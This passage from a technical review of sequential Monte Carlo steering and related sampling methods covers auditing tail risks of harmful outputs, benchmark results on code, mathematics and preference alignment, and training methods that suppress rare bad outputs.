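The weighted ensemble also gives a more accurate estimate than twisted SMC when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true probability to 2.89 × 10⁻⁴. Samples from twisted SMC, which targeted the old definition, gave an estimate of 1.13 × 10⁻⁴. Three versions of the weighted ensemble that used activations gave estimates between 2.85 and 2.95 × 10⁻⁴.

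### Auditing a fine-tuned model

One pass through a fine-tuned model gives the exact probability q(x) of any answer, so an auditor can put it straight into the two divergence formulas. For a full SMC sampler, the auditor has only the bounds. In both cases, the auditor still needs log Z, as well as samples from the target for KL(σ ‖ q). The auditor also needs the original model, the reward and β, because published weights alone do not define a target.

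An audit of a fine-tuned model stays valid for the prompts it covers until someone changes the weights or the sampling settings. With SMC steering, changing the number of particles, the twist or the resampling threshold changes the output distribution, even though the base model stays the same. But unlike ordinary generation from a fine-tuned model, every SMC run produces an effective sample size and an estimate of the normalizing constant Z, which can reveal some failures as they happen.

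A fine-tuned model is worse at enforcing hard rules, because its softmax gives every forbidden answer some probability unless the program masks or cuts off some tokens. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in practice in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by putting 313 harmful requests to five safety-tuned models. When Llama-3.1-8B always output its most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Some of the increase may come from errors by the automatic judge, because a judge that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one sample for 63% of requests.

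Auditors therefore need the probability of a violation, not just an example. Angell and colleagues estimate this probability by importance sampling. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change with importance weights. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near 10⁻⁴.

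Yang and colleagues go further. They fine-tune a copy of the model to produce the rare output and again use weights to correct the estimate. They tested the method on events such as the appearance of a particular token, because next-token probabilities give an accurate reference value for these. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2 Small, 95% of the estimates from 128 samples were typically within a factor of 15 of the true value. Training the copy requires 38,400 generated texts per event, which is worthwhile only for very rare events. For a sequence of three common words with a probability of 0.0026, the whole procedure took about 60 times as much computation as direct sampling.

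SMC can also be used to audit a model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses it to move through a series of increasingly severe events and calculates a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. For example, if there are six stages and each is reached one time in ten from the one before, the probability of reaching the last is one in a million.

All these estimates can still miss a region of possible answers. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) avoids sampling and computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that an answer passes a given checker. Its algorithm explores the tree of possible answers, always extending the most probable unfinished one. The lower bound is the total probability of the finished answers that pass, and the upper bound adds the probability that is still unresolved. In the A/B example, resolving every answer that begins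 with A gives 0.08 valid, 0.72 invalid and 0.20 unresolved, so the probability of a valid answer is between 0.08 and 0.28. Resolving B as well gives exactly 0.26.

For a hard constraint on a base model, this chance is Z, so the method can bound Z without exact target samples. Long, varied answers are harder to bound because their probability is spread over so many texts that much of it stays unresolved. In tests for private data, insecure code and toxic text, on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, the method certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling-based verifier did.

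Each of these audits covers one prompt at a time. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a prompt, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Wadhwa and colleagues extended their bounds to a distribution of prompts by verifying a random sample. For every model and task they tested, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in their distribution were risky, with 95% confidence.

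## Results on code, structured output and mathematics

Most published results for SMC steering come from code, structured text and mathematics, because users mostly care about accuracy, which is easy to measure when a program can check the answers. A sampler can closely match its target distribution and still return wrong answers, since the target may include many of them.

### Four tasks with hand-written checks

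Loula and colleagues ran the widest comparison of this kind, using the grammars and checks described earlier. In the planning task, the model translates a description of a goal in a world of up to ten blocks into a planning language. In the data-science problems, from the DS-1000 benchmark, it writes Python that uses libraries such as NumPy and pandas. The SQL questions come from Spider, where a query is correct if it returns the same results as the reference query. In the molecule task, the model is given 20 examples and generates one more, which receives a drug-likeness score between 0 and 1.

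The base model for data science was a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. The other tasks used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, in its pretrained version for goals and molecules and its instruction-tuned version for SQL. The weighted methods used ten particles. Each score is an average over the particles, weighted by their final weights, so 0.42 is the chance that one particle drawn by weight is right, not the chance that at least one of the ten is.

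| Method | Planning goals | Molecules | Data science | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Grammar mask | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
| Mask and weight correction | 0.083 | 0.228 | – | 0.597 |
| Mask, correction and resampling | 0.401 | 0.205 | – | 0.596 |
| Mask and expensive check | 0.289 | 0.392 | – | 0.581 |
| Mask, correction and expensive check | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.346 | 0.618 |
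| Full SMC (all of these) | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

The data-science column has gaps because that task used no grammar.

Full SMC scored highest on every task, but the source of the gain varied. On SQL, most of it came from the grammar and the weight correction, and resampling had no measurable effect. On data science, about two-thirds came from checking whether the code ran, and the rest came from resampling. On molecules, resampling helped only when the sampler also had the compute-intensive check. With the grammar alone, resampling made no real difference (0.228 without it, 0.205 with it), since the weights gave little indication of which partial molecules were promising.

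On planning, resampling with only the grammar raised the score from 0.083 to 0.401, close to full SMC's score. The two grammar-only methods have the same target, so their scores should converge as particles are added, but with 50 particles they were further apart, at 0.069 without resampling and 0.595 with it. Importance sampling may still have been far from the target, or one of the table entries may be wrong. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the grammar-only scores were 0.037 and 0.052, and the compute-intensive check accounted for most of full SMC's 0.125, so the larger model's results alone are not good grounds for concluding that the check hardly matters.

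The base model had less information than the sampler, whose checks used the test case supplied with each programming problem, though only to detect crashes, and a correct plan for each planning problem. The "mask and expensive check" row is a fairer baseline because that method applies the same check to ten finished answers. Full SMC still beat it by 0.13 on goals, 0.19 on molecules and 0.04 on SQL.

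Steering with full SMC also let small models outscore larger ones that didn't use it. On data science, an 8-billion-parameter model with full SMC scored 0.285, against 0.213 for the unsteered 70-billion-parameter model. On molecules, a 1-billion-parameter model with full SMC scored 0.517, against 0.189 for the 8-billion-parameter model with a grammar mask. SQL was the exception, where the steered small model scored 0.348 and the unsteered larger one scored 0.531.

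Loula and colleagues also report that the 70-billion-parameter model with SMC outperformed Codex-002, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had fine-tuned for code. The comparison is dated, because Codex-002 is from 2022. It is also uneven, because the Codex score comes from an earlier paper in which the model could not run its code and discard attempts that crashed.

More particles helped mainly on planning, where the score rose from 0.319 with 5 particles to 0.611 with 50. The SQL score stayed at 0.62 throughout. The extra checks rarely took more than about 30 milliseconds per token.

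Some evidence suggests that better sampling caused the better scores. On one representative problem per task, the methods that ignored the weight correction were further from the target, and resampling brought the output closer on planning and data science, two of the tasks where it also raised accuracy. Resampling also made the weights more informative. On molecules, it raised the correlation between an answer's share of the weight and its score from 0.57 to 0.83. On data science the correlation reached only 0.37, which is unsurprising because the check there detects crashes but not wrong results.

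### A comparison with supervised fine-tuning

None of those experiments included a model fine-tuned on the same task, but McCurdy and colleagues' work on grammar for language learners does. An earlier team had asked Llama 3.1 8B to continue a conversation while using between one and six specified constructions. They tried supervised fine-tuning on dialogue turns that contained the constructions, and guided decoding with FUDGE, the trained predictor described earlier, which steered a single answer. McCurdy and colleagues reran the same conversations with SMC and scored all the outputs with the same language-model judge.

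| Llama 3.1 8B | One construction | Six constructions | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 70.6% | 42.0% | 53.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 76.0% | 44.7% | 56.2% |
| Guided decoding | 81.6% | 65.3% | 69.1% |
| Fine-tuning and guided decoding | 86.5% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| SMC, 4 particles | 79.8% | 60.3% | 67.5% |
| SMC, 8 particles | 82.5% | 66.7% | 71.6% |
| SMC, 32 particles | 86.6% | 68.2% | 78.1% |

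Fine-tuning improved the average by only 2.4 points, and SMC beat it with as few as four particles. SMC's lead was widest where several constructions had to appear together. A new combination needs no new training, since the program multiplies the potentials. But this was one supervised run on automatically selected dialogue, with no reinforcement learning against the checker, so it is weak evidence of how well a more thorough fine-tuning effort would do. The fine-tuned model also wrote only one answer, while SMC generated up to 32 and returned the one with the highest weight. Returning the highest-weighted answer is closer to searching for a good answer than to sampling from the target distribution.

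Steering only slightly lowered the quality of the rest of the reply. When the number of particles rose from one to 32, the judge's average rating fell from 4.12 to 3.94 for appropriateness and from 4.56 to 4.50 for grammatical correctness. In the earlier team's work, combining fine-tuning with guided decoding lowered the ratings more, from 4.45 to 3.45 for appropriateness and from 2.90 to 2.02 for correctness.

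The gains were largest for very small models. On five constructions with detailed prompts, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2 went from 58% with one particle to 98% with eight. The best earlier result was 96%, from a 70-billion-parameter model whose replies went through a validation step. All the models in that experiment were already instruction-tuned.

Results across the whole catalogue of grammar skills were less favourable to steering. GPT-5.4, a frontier model, wrote the potentials, which were used to steer Llama 3.1 8B with 16 particles. The steered model used the right construction 89% of the time at beginner level and 72% at upper-intermediate level. GPT-5.4, answering directly in one attempt, used it 95% and 97% of the time. Steering is useful here if the model has to run on a learner's own device, but someone who can afford to call GPT-5.4 for every reply would do better to use that.

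### Mathematics with a process reward model

A parser can't check whether a partial proof is on track, so samplers for mathematics usually rely on a trained model to judge it. *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025), later published as *Rollout Roulette*, used a process reward model with 7 billion parameters to score every partial solution after each step of reasoning. The sampler then resampled the partial solutions based on those scores. The comparison includes weighted best-of-64, which adds up the scores of attempts that reach the same answer, and a tree search called DVTS, which is a parallel form of beam search. With a budget of 64 solutions, the accuracies on MATH500 were as follows.

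| Model (all instruction-tuned) | One greedy answer | Weighted best-of-64 | Tree search | Particle filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8% | 47.8% | 52.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9% | 59.0% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0% | 82.8% | 83.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6% | 84.6% | 85.4% | 87.0% |

With the same reward model, the particle filter beat weighted best-of-64 by 12 to 15 points on the two Llama models and by about 2.5 points on the two Qwen models, which were specialised for mathematics. Most of the Qwen models' improvement came from making many attempts and choosing among them, as in Hwang and colleagues' agent experiments.

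With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, however, the particle filter needed a budget of 8 to match the tree search with a budget of 128.

Puri and colleagues point out that the steered 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 87.0%, the same as o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, however, it solved 23.3%, compared with 40.0% for o1-preview. That test has only 30 problems, so the particle filter's 3.3-point lead over the tree search with this model amounts to one problem.

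In the smallest case, the judge was about seven times the size of the model it judged, so some of the mathematical knowledge must have come from the judge. Every model had also been fine-tuned before sampling, so the results support adding sequential Monte Carlo to fine-tuning but don't show whether it can replace fine-tuning.

The accuracy figures also do not show that the algorithm samples accurately from its stated target. That target multiplies the scores of the individual steps, but the version that worked best scored each partial solution as a whole and resampled in proportion to the exponential of that score.

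### The comparison with GRPO

Markovic-Voronov and colleagues compared steered base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using the sampler with lookahead and rejuvenation described earlier for the steering. They tested the models on HumanEval, MATH500 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Base model | MATH500: SMC | MATH500: GRPO | HumanEval: SMC | HumanEval: GRPO | GPQA: SMC | GPQA: GRPO |
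|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.0% | 74.0% | 87.8% | 56.1% | 38.4% | 35.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 78.2% | 78.5% | 85.4% | 53.7% | 42.4% | 39.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 60.4% | 49.2% | 78.1% | 52.4% | 42.4% | 33.3% |

(The paper's abstract gives 78.4% for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, slightly below the figure in its results.)

The gap of more than 30 points on HumanEval is the least informative result here, though it is the most striking. The GRPO models were trained on MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, so HumanEval tested whether training in mathematics carries over to programming. The sampler ran unit tests on the growing code every 64 tokens. The grading also used unit tests, and the description of the method mentions no separate set for steering. If they were the same tests, the sampler used the grading tests to guide the code it generated.

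The comparison is more even in mathematics because both methods had math-specific help. GRPO trained the model on mathematics problems, and the SMC sampler used a process reward model while generating answers. SMC scored 5 points higher than GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B and 11 points higher on DeepSeek-Math-7B, but a fraction of a point lower on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Even there, SMC used more computation. It generated 16 particles and needed further computation for lookahead and rejuvenation, whereas the GRPO model wrote a single answer. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues took the GRPO scores from earlier papers and did not try to equalise the computation. Nobody gave the GRPO model 16 attempts and the same reward model to choose among them, which is how a company with both would use them.

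The best-of-N baseline was also at a disadvantage because it ranked finished answers by their probability under the base model, not by the tests or the reward model. It scored 60.9% on HumanEval with Qwen2.5-7B, but this doesn't show what the score would have been if the unit tests had been used to choose among 16 independent programs.

The GRPO scores may also understate what reinforcement learning can do, because they come from an unstable recipe that represents the method poorly. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) reports that the same baseline reached 78.5% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B but collapsed to 40.6% on MATH500 and 13.4% on HumanEval with Phi-3.5.

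### Sampling without any reward

Part of the gain from reinforcement learning may be possible without a reward. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) offers one explanation, that this training teaches the model few new ways of reasoning and mainly makes it produce outputs that were already likely more often. If likely solutions are also more often correct, sharpening the base model's own distribution should be enough. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) relays a description of such gains as computational rather than statistical, meaning that good answers become easier to sample although the model learns nothing new about which answers are right.

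Power sampling does this. It has the same target as Power-SMC, the base model's distribution over whole answers raised to a power α greater than 1:

π_α(x) = p₀(x)^α / Σ p₀(x′)^α

The potential is therefore p₀(x)^(α−1). *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) shows that this is equivalent to a reward of β(α − 1) · log p₀(x). With α = 4, a common choice, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

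Low-temperature sampling takes less compute than power sampling and applies the power to each next-token distribution separately. Power sampling applies it to the probability of the complete answer, which gives more weight to openings followed by a few highly probable endings. Suppose an answer opens with C with probability 0.6 or D with probability 0.4. Ten equally likely endings can follow C, but only one can follow D. With a power of 2, low-temperature sampling picks C 69% of the time, since the squared probabilities are 0.36 for C and 0.16 for D. Under power sampling, each of the ten answers through C has probability 0.06, and their squares add up to 0.036. The single answer through D has probability 0.4, which squares to 0.16, so power sampling picks D 82% of the time.

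Karan and Du introduced the method in 2025. According to *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026), their sampler rewrites the answer from a random point onwards, then accepts or rejects the change with a Metropolis–Hastings test.

The early results looked close to those of reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, Markovic-Voronov and colleagues list 49.8% for ordinary sampling, 62.8% for low temperature, 70.6% for Karan and Du's method and 74.0% for GRPO. Karan and Du's method therefore closed most of the gap between ordinary sampling and GRPO without a reward, a verifier or any training. But lowering the temperature, which requires no extra computation, closed more than half of that gap by itself.

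Comparisons across papers need care because their baselines differ so much. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues report 49.6% for ordinary sampling from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, while Ahmadi and colleagues measured 65.0%. This 15.4-point gap is larger than most of the effects in dispute. Ahmadi and colleagues list GRPO scores beside their own and warn that the prompts, graders and budgets differ.

They also tested the released version of Qwen3-4B, which had already been trained to follow instructions and reason. Compared with ordinary sampling, Power-SMC lowered this model's score from 82.0% to 79.0% on MATH500 and from 18.9% to 15.6% on AIME problems. A vote among the particles recovered most of the loss on MATH500 but none on AIME. On HumanEval, Power-SMC raised the score from 63.4% to 71.3%. The mathematics results are what one would expect if training had already sharpened the model in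 that area.

The newest models steered in these experiments are from the Qwen3 family, released in 2025, and none of the steered models has more than 70 billion parameters. The experiments therefore don't test how much a sampler would improve the leading models of 2026.

### A controlled test of power sampling

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed several of these uncertainties by training their own GRPO models from the same base models and giving every method the same prompts and output limit.

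| Base model, MATH500 | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 76.0% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.2% | 49.7% | 59.3% |

Power sampling gained two to four points and stayed about ten points behind GRPO. The gain was smaller partly because the baseline already used a temperature of 0.6. On AIME problems, power sampling gave no consistent improvement over always choosing the most likely token. It also handled long answers badly. The share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%.

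Power sampling made the 4-billion-parameter model more reliable on problems it could already solve, without increasing the number it could solve. With eight attempts per problem, it solved 400 of the 500 MATH500 problems at least once, compared with 408 for ordinary sampling.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the source of the rest of the GRPO gain. They generated text with the 4-billion-parameter base model, but used the GRPO model's most likely next token whenever it differed from the base model's. Replacing these tokens, about 4% of the total, raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the GRPO model itself. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the GRPO model's usual first word, was alone enough to raise accuracy to 13.2%.

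Using the base model's most likely token at the points of disagreement, after the same opening, gave an accuracy of only 14.7%. This is hard to explain if reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model's distribution. Reinforcement learning changed few decisions, but many of the changes that mattered were to tokens the base model rated less likely. A sampler without a reward has nothing to steer it towards those tokens. One guided by a good verifier might choose them, but this experiment did not test that.

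The same data allow a version of the comparison that is missing for SMC and GRPO, with both models given the same number of attempts. If a perfect checker could pick from 16 attempts, the base model would solve 30.0% of the AIME problems and the GRPO model would solve 40.0%. The GRPO model solves 19.3% with one attempt, so comparing that figure with the base model's 30.0% would make sampling look better than GRPO.

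### Training towards the sampler's target

Talwar and colleagues doubt that power samplers reach their target distribution. They ran Power-SMC with 64 particles and α = 4. Between resampling steps, the effective sample size fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens, and the final particles shared only six distinct openings. Varying α from 1.5 to 4 hardly changed the probabilities of the finished answers, although it changes the target a great deal. A much simpler procedure, which periodically copied the most probable partial answers and discarded the rest, reproduced most of the accuracy gains.

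They then used fine-tuning to test whether the target was worth reaching. Since the power distribution is the optimum of the penalised objective with log-probability as the reward, they could train a small add-on to the model to approximate it. The trained model came much closer to the target than the samplers had, but it beat low-temperature sampling only when the base model already suited the task reasonably well, and the gains were noisy. So for power sampling, unlike the sampling with informative checks that Loula and colleagues studied, higher accuracy does not indicate better sampling.

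*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) had more success with a similar idea. Sampling with 16 candidates improved the untrained model by 12.4 points. Training the model to imitate the power distribution improved it by 11.6 points with a single generation per question. Running the sampler on the trained model added another 1.6 points.

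## Results on harmful outputs and human preferences

Steering a model away from harm requires a learned model to judge its outputs. In mid-2025, *Saffron-1* still described extra computation at generation time as an uncharted approach to safety. Studies that compare steered models with safety-trained or preference-trained ones mostly use best-of-N, beam search, guided decoding or Markov chain Monte Carlo. Like SMC, these methods keep the base model fixed and rely on a scorer, but studies that use them don't test resampling. The toxic-story experiments did use SMC, but to produce harmful text.

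### Helpfulness under a limit on harm

A model that refuses every request is harmless and useless. Safe RLHF, a fine-tuning method, therefore trains two scorers on separate human judgements, a reward model r for helpfulness and a cost model c for harm. It then maximises the usual penalised objective while keeping the average cost below a limit τ:

maximise E_q[r(x)] − β · KL(q ‖ p₀), subject to E_q[c(x)] ≤ τ

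Chittepu and colleagues apply the same idea to a fixed model and call their method Lagrangian reward augmentation (LARA). A number λ, zero or greater, acts as the price of harm, and the combined score r(x) − λ · c(x) takes the place of the reward. For a given λ, the best distribution is

σ_λ(x) = p₀(x) · exp( (r(x) − λ · c(x)) / β ) / Z_λ

Raising λ never raises the average cost under σ_λ, so a binary search can find the smallest λ that meets the limit.

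Suppose the base model is equally likely to give a helpful but harmful answer, with reward 1 and cost 1, or a refusal, with reward 0 and cost −1. With β = 1 and λ = 0, the target contains 73% harmful answers and the average cost is 0.46. Limiting the average cost to −0.5 takes a λ of about 1.05, which reduces the harmful share to 25%. The limit still allows these harmful answers because it applies only to the average, whereas a hard constraint would exclude them all.

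To set λ in practice, Chittepu and colleagues drew 20 answers from the base model for each of 2,000 prompts and reweighted them with the formula. They chose a value near the top of the estimated range, in case users' prompts differed from the calibration prompts. With Llama 3.2 3B and best-of-20, they tried a series of limits (lower costs mean less harm):

| Limit on average cost | Price λ | Average cost reached |
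|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none works | – |

Meeting the limit on harm becomes much harder as the limit approaches the lowest harm score among the base model's own answers. Selection can't meet a limit below that score, but training on safer examples could help.

The comparison with fine-tuning used Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B as base models, which the experimenters had first tuned to follow instructions. The fine-tuning methods were Safe RLHF and SafeDPO, a version of DPO that takes safety labels into account. Separate 7-billion-parameter reward and cost models scored the Llama outputs on 1,024 test prompts. Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. Best-of-20 with the calibrated score was more helpful than SafeDPO and similarly harmless. A second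 judge, GPT-4o-mini, also ranked Safe RLHF first and rated best-of-20 about equal to SafeDPO.

However, GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed whether λ was zero, calibrated or deliberately too high. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that this judge merges helpfulness and harmlessness. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the grading models. Their explanation is plausible, but the ratings would also hardly change if the combined score mainly removed features that only similar cost models penalise.

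Chittepu and colleagues also tried the combined score in three guided decoding methods, which adjust each token's probability. ARGS, which scores unfinished answers with a reward model trained on finished ones, did badly on helpfulness. So did PARGS, which gives every opening the same label as the full answer it came from. CD-Q was the strongest of the three. It learns to predict the reward a partial answer will eventually receive, much as a twist function does. An SMC sampler would need a similar predictor. It could use exp((r − λc)/β) as its potential without changing the calibration formula, though they did not test this.

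A limit on average harm can still allow a few very harmful answers. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each answer its own harm budget. Its method, InferenceGuard, subtracts the harm score of each new piece of text from the budget and heavily penalizes an answer that uses it up. A small network uses the base model's internal state to predict whether a partial answer will finish within budget and how helpful it will be. Beam search then generates several continuations at a time and keeps the best-scoring ones.

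The title refers to a theorem that the optimal policy for this problem stays within budget with probability one, if any policy can. InferenceGuard, the practical system, has an imperfect predictor and a limited number of beams, so the theorem doesn't guarantee its results. On test prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, 91.04% of its answers stayed within budget when the base model was Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training. With Beaver-7B-v3, which had already been fine-tuned for safety, the figure was 100%, and InferenceGuard also earned the highest reward of the steering methods tested.

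The same cost model defines the budget and grades the outputs, so both percentages measure how well the search satisfies that model. People's judgments of which outputs are harmful might differ from the model's scores.

### Samplers against DPO

DPO and a reward-guided sampler can be compared fairly when both start from the same model and learn from the same preferences. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) comes closest to such a comparison. It uses the openly released Tülu 3 family, which includes an 8-billion-parameter model tuned on supervised examples, a DPO model trained further from it on 271,000 preference pairs, and a reward model trained on the same preference data.

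Their sampler, QAlign, is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. It works on one complete answer x at a time:

1. Pick a random position in the answer.
2. Let the base model rewrite everything from that position onwards, giving x′.
3. Accept the new answer with probability min(1, exp((r(x′) − r(x))/β) · |x|/|x′|), where |x| is the length of x in tokens. Otherwise keep the old one.

This is the Metropolis–Hastings test from the rejuvenation step, with σ as its target. The base model's probabilities cancel because the base model generates the new ending. The length ratio corrects for longer answers having more positions to pick from. With β = 0.5, the value used here, the sampler accepts a new answer whose reward is lower by 0.5 about 37% of the time if it is as long as the current answer, and about 18% of the time if it is twice as long. QAlign needs only the ability to continue a given text,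 so it can work through some APIs that hide token probabilities.

Each method generated 1,024 answers per question. For four of the benchmarks, Faria and Smith took a vote among the answers. For IFEval, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, they chose the answer whose wording was most similar to the others. In the table, the weighted vote is importance sampling with the base model as the proposal.

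| Benchmark | Best-of-N | Plain vote | Weighted vote | QAlign | DPO model, plain vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA (misleading questions) | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
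| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

QAlign had the higher average, but the DPO model was ahead on three of the five benchmarks, by less than a point each time. Most of QAlign's lead came from TruthfulQA, without which the averages would differ by 0.3 points. The DPO model also made fewer errors when both had small compute budgets, and QAlign overtook it only after many more samples. With enough computation, sampling roughly matched DPO on these benchmarks, but none of them measures harmlessness.

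The weighted vote has the same target as QAlign but scored eight points lower on average, and on IFEval it did much worse than a method that ignores the reward model. One likely reason is that a few answers held most of the weight, a weakness of importance sampling that SMC is meant to reduce by resampling early. Faria and Smith did not include SMC, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have matched QAlign.

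Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *STARS*, tested a simpler method on conversations from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies. STARS generates a block of 15 or 30 tokens, scores the text with a reward model, and either keeps the block or tries again. It grows a single answer, so there are no competing particles to reweight. On 300 prompts, GPT-4o compared each method's replies with those of the unsteered model. The figures are the share of comparisons that the method won or tied:

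| Base model | DPO | STARS | CARDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 56.4% | 60.2% | 64.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.5% | 64.5% | 69.8% |

The four-point lead of STARS over DPO could easily be due to chance. With 300 prompts, it is about one standard error if the two sets of comparisons are independent. In a separate efficiency test on the same dataset, STARS had a win rate of only 51.2%, barely above the 50% assigned to ordinary sampling. CARDS, an earlier rejection sampler that ends each block where the model becomes uncertain, had a win rate of 51.5%. GPT-4o's verdicts also don't separate harmlessness from helpfulness, so a method could score well by giving fuller answers to harmless questions.

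The samplers described so far all need a reward model, which DPO does not. *PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement by training a guidance network directly on preferences. During training, the base model completes a partial answer twice, once by always taking the most likely token and once by random sampling. A judge picks the better completion, and the network learns the probability P that the sampled one wins. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds log(P/(1 − P)) equal the difference in reward between the two completions. The network can therefore guide the choice of tokens, much as a twist does, without a separate reward model.

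On GSM8K, PITA raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 69.1% to 77.1%. Training a reward model on preferences and then using it to guide the model gave 67.2%. The preferences came from a language model, not from people.

Bobbili and colleagues compared PITA with DPO only on an artificial puzzle, in which GPT-2 has to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. The pretrained model had learned to pick a first step at random. PITA solved more than 99% of the puzzles in all three versions, while DPO solved 38% of the easiest version and none of the other two. The DPO model no longer gave the right paths any probability. This is a failure of fine-tuning, but results on a puzzle with one correct path are weak evidence about training on human preferences, where many answers are acceptable.

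### Finding bad outputs in order to train them away

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* uses sampling to improve fine-tuning, whereas all the methods above use sampling in place of fine-tuning. Its method, RePULSe, addresses a weakness of reinforcement learning, which directly suppresses a bad answer only when the model produces it during training. As training makes bad answers rarer, it has fewer chances to suppress them. With batches of 500 answers, an output with a probability of one in a million appears about once in 2,000 batches. A system that answers billions of queries would still produce it thousands of times.

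RePULSe deliberately samples bad answers and lowers their probability. Each update moves the weights of the model in training, p, in the direction

E_p[ (r(x) − b) · ∇ log p(x) ] − α · E_bad[ ∇ log p(x) ]

The first term is REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm. It raises the probability of answers whose reward is above b, the average for other answers to the same prompt, and lowers the rest. The second term lowers the probability of answers from a distribution of bad outputs, and α sets its strength. That distribution is

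σ_bad(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(−κ · r(x))

where a larger κ gives more emphasis to low rewards. The factor p(x) directs attention to bad answers that the current model might really write. Suppose one answer in a thousand is bad, with a reward of −1, and the others have a reward of 1. With κ = 5, bad answers make up 96% of σ_bad.

Sampling from σ_bad is the same kind of problem as sampling from any other target. RePULSe trains a second language model q alongside p, uses q as the proposal, and corrects its samples with importance weights. It does not resample partial answers, so the method is importance sampling rather than full SMC. RePULSe trains q with a variant of contrastive twist learning, in which the twist for each token is the ratio of its probability under q to its probability under p. Since q is itself a language model, it can generate text without running p at every token.

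Contrastive learning suits this purpose because it penalises q when it misses some kinds of bad output, and training can't directly suppress bad outputs that q never finds. DPG, which was also tried, did worse in the larger experiments. When all of q's samples for a prompt were identical, DPG made that answer even more likely, so q could get stuck on it. In contrastive learning, the two terms cancel in this case, so q doesn't change.

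In a toy experiment to test the basic idea, DistilGPT2, a very small model, generated two tokens after "This man is a", and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. An output counted as bad if it contained a token from a short list, mostly swear words. Because outputs were only two tokens long, the researchers could calculate the total probability of bad outputs exactly. PPO and REINFORCE reduced it quickly at first and then made little further progress. RePULSe continued to reduce it, reaching a much lower level with almost the same average reward. The trained model's typical outputs were phrases such as "member member", because the classifier didn't penalize repetition and this run had no KL penalty. With a strong KL penalty, the outputs included "good man" and "college professor".

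The larger experiments used two instruction-tuned models: SmolLM, with 135 million parameters, wrote up to 20 tokens, and Llama 3.2, with 1 billion, wrote up to 100. The 20,000 training prompts mixed hostile and ordinary requests. An answer counted as bad if its reward fell below a low threshold, which the researchers chose by reading examples. The proposal used half of RePULSe's samples, so the competing methods made twice as many updates to the main model. RePULSe still achieved a better trade-off between average performance and the probability of bad answers, though for SmolLM only at the lower end of that probability. It also did better than a version that drew its bad answers from p itself, which suggests that part of the gain came from the learned proposal.

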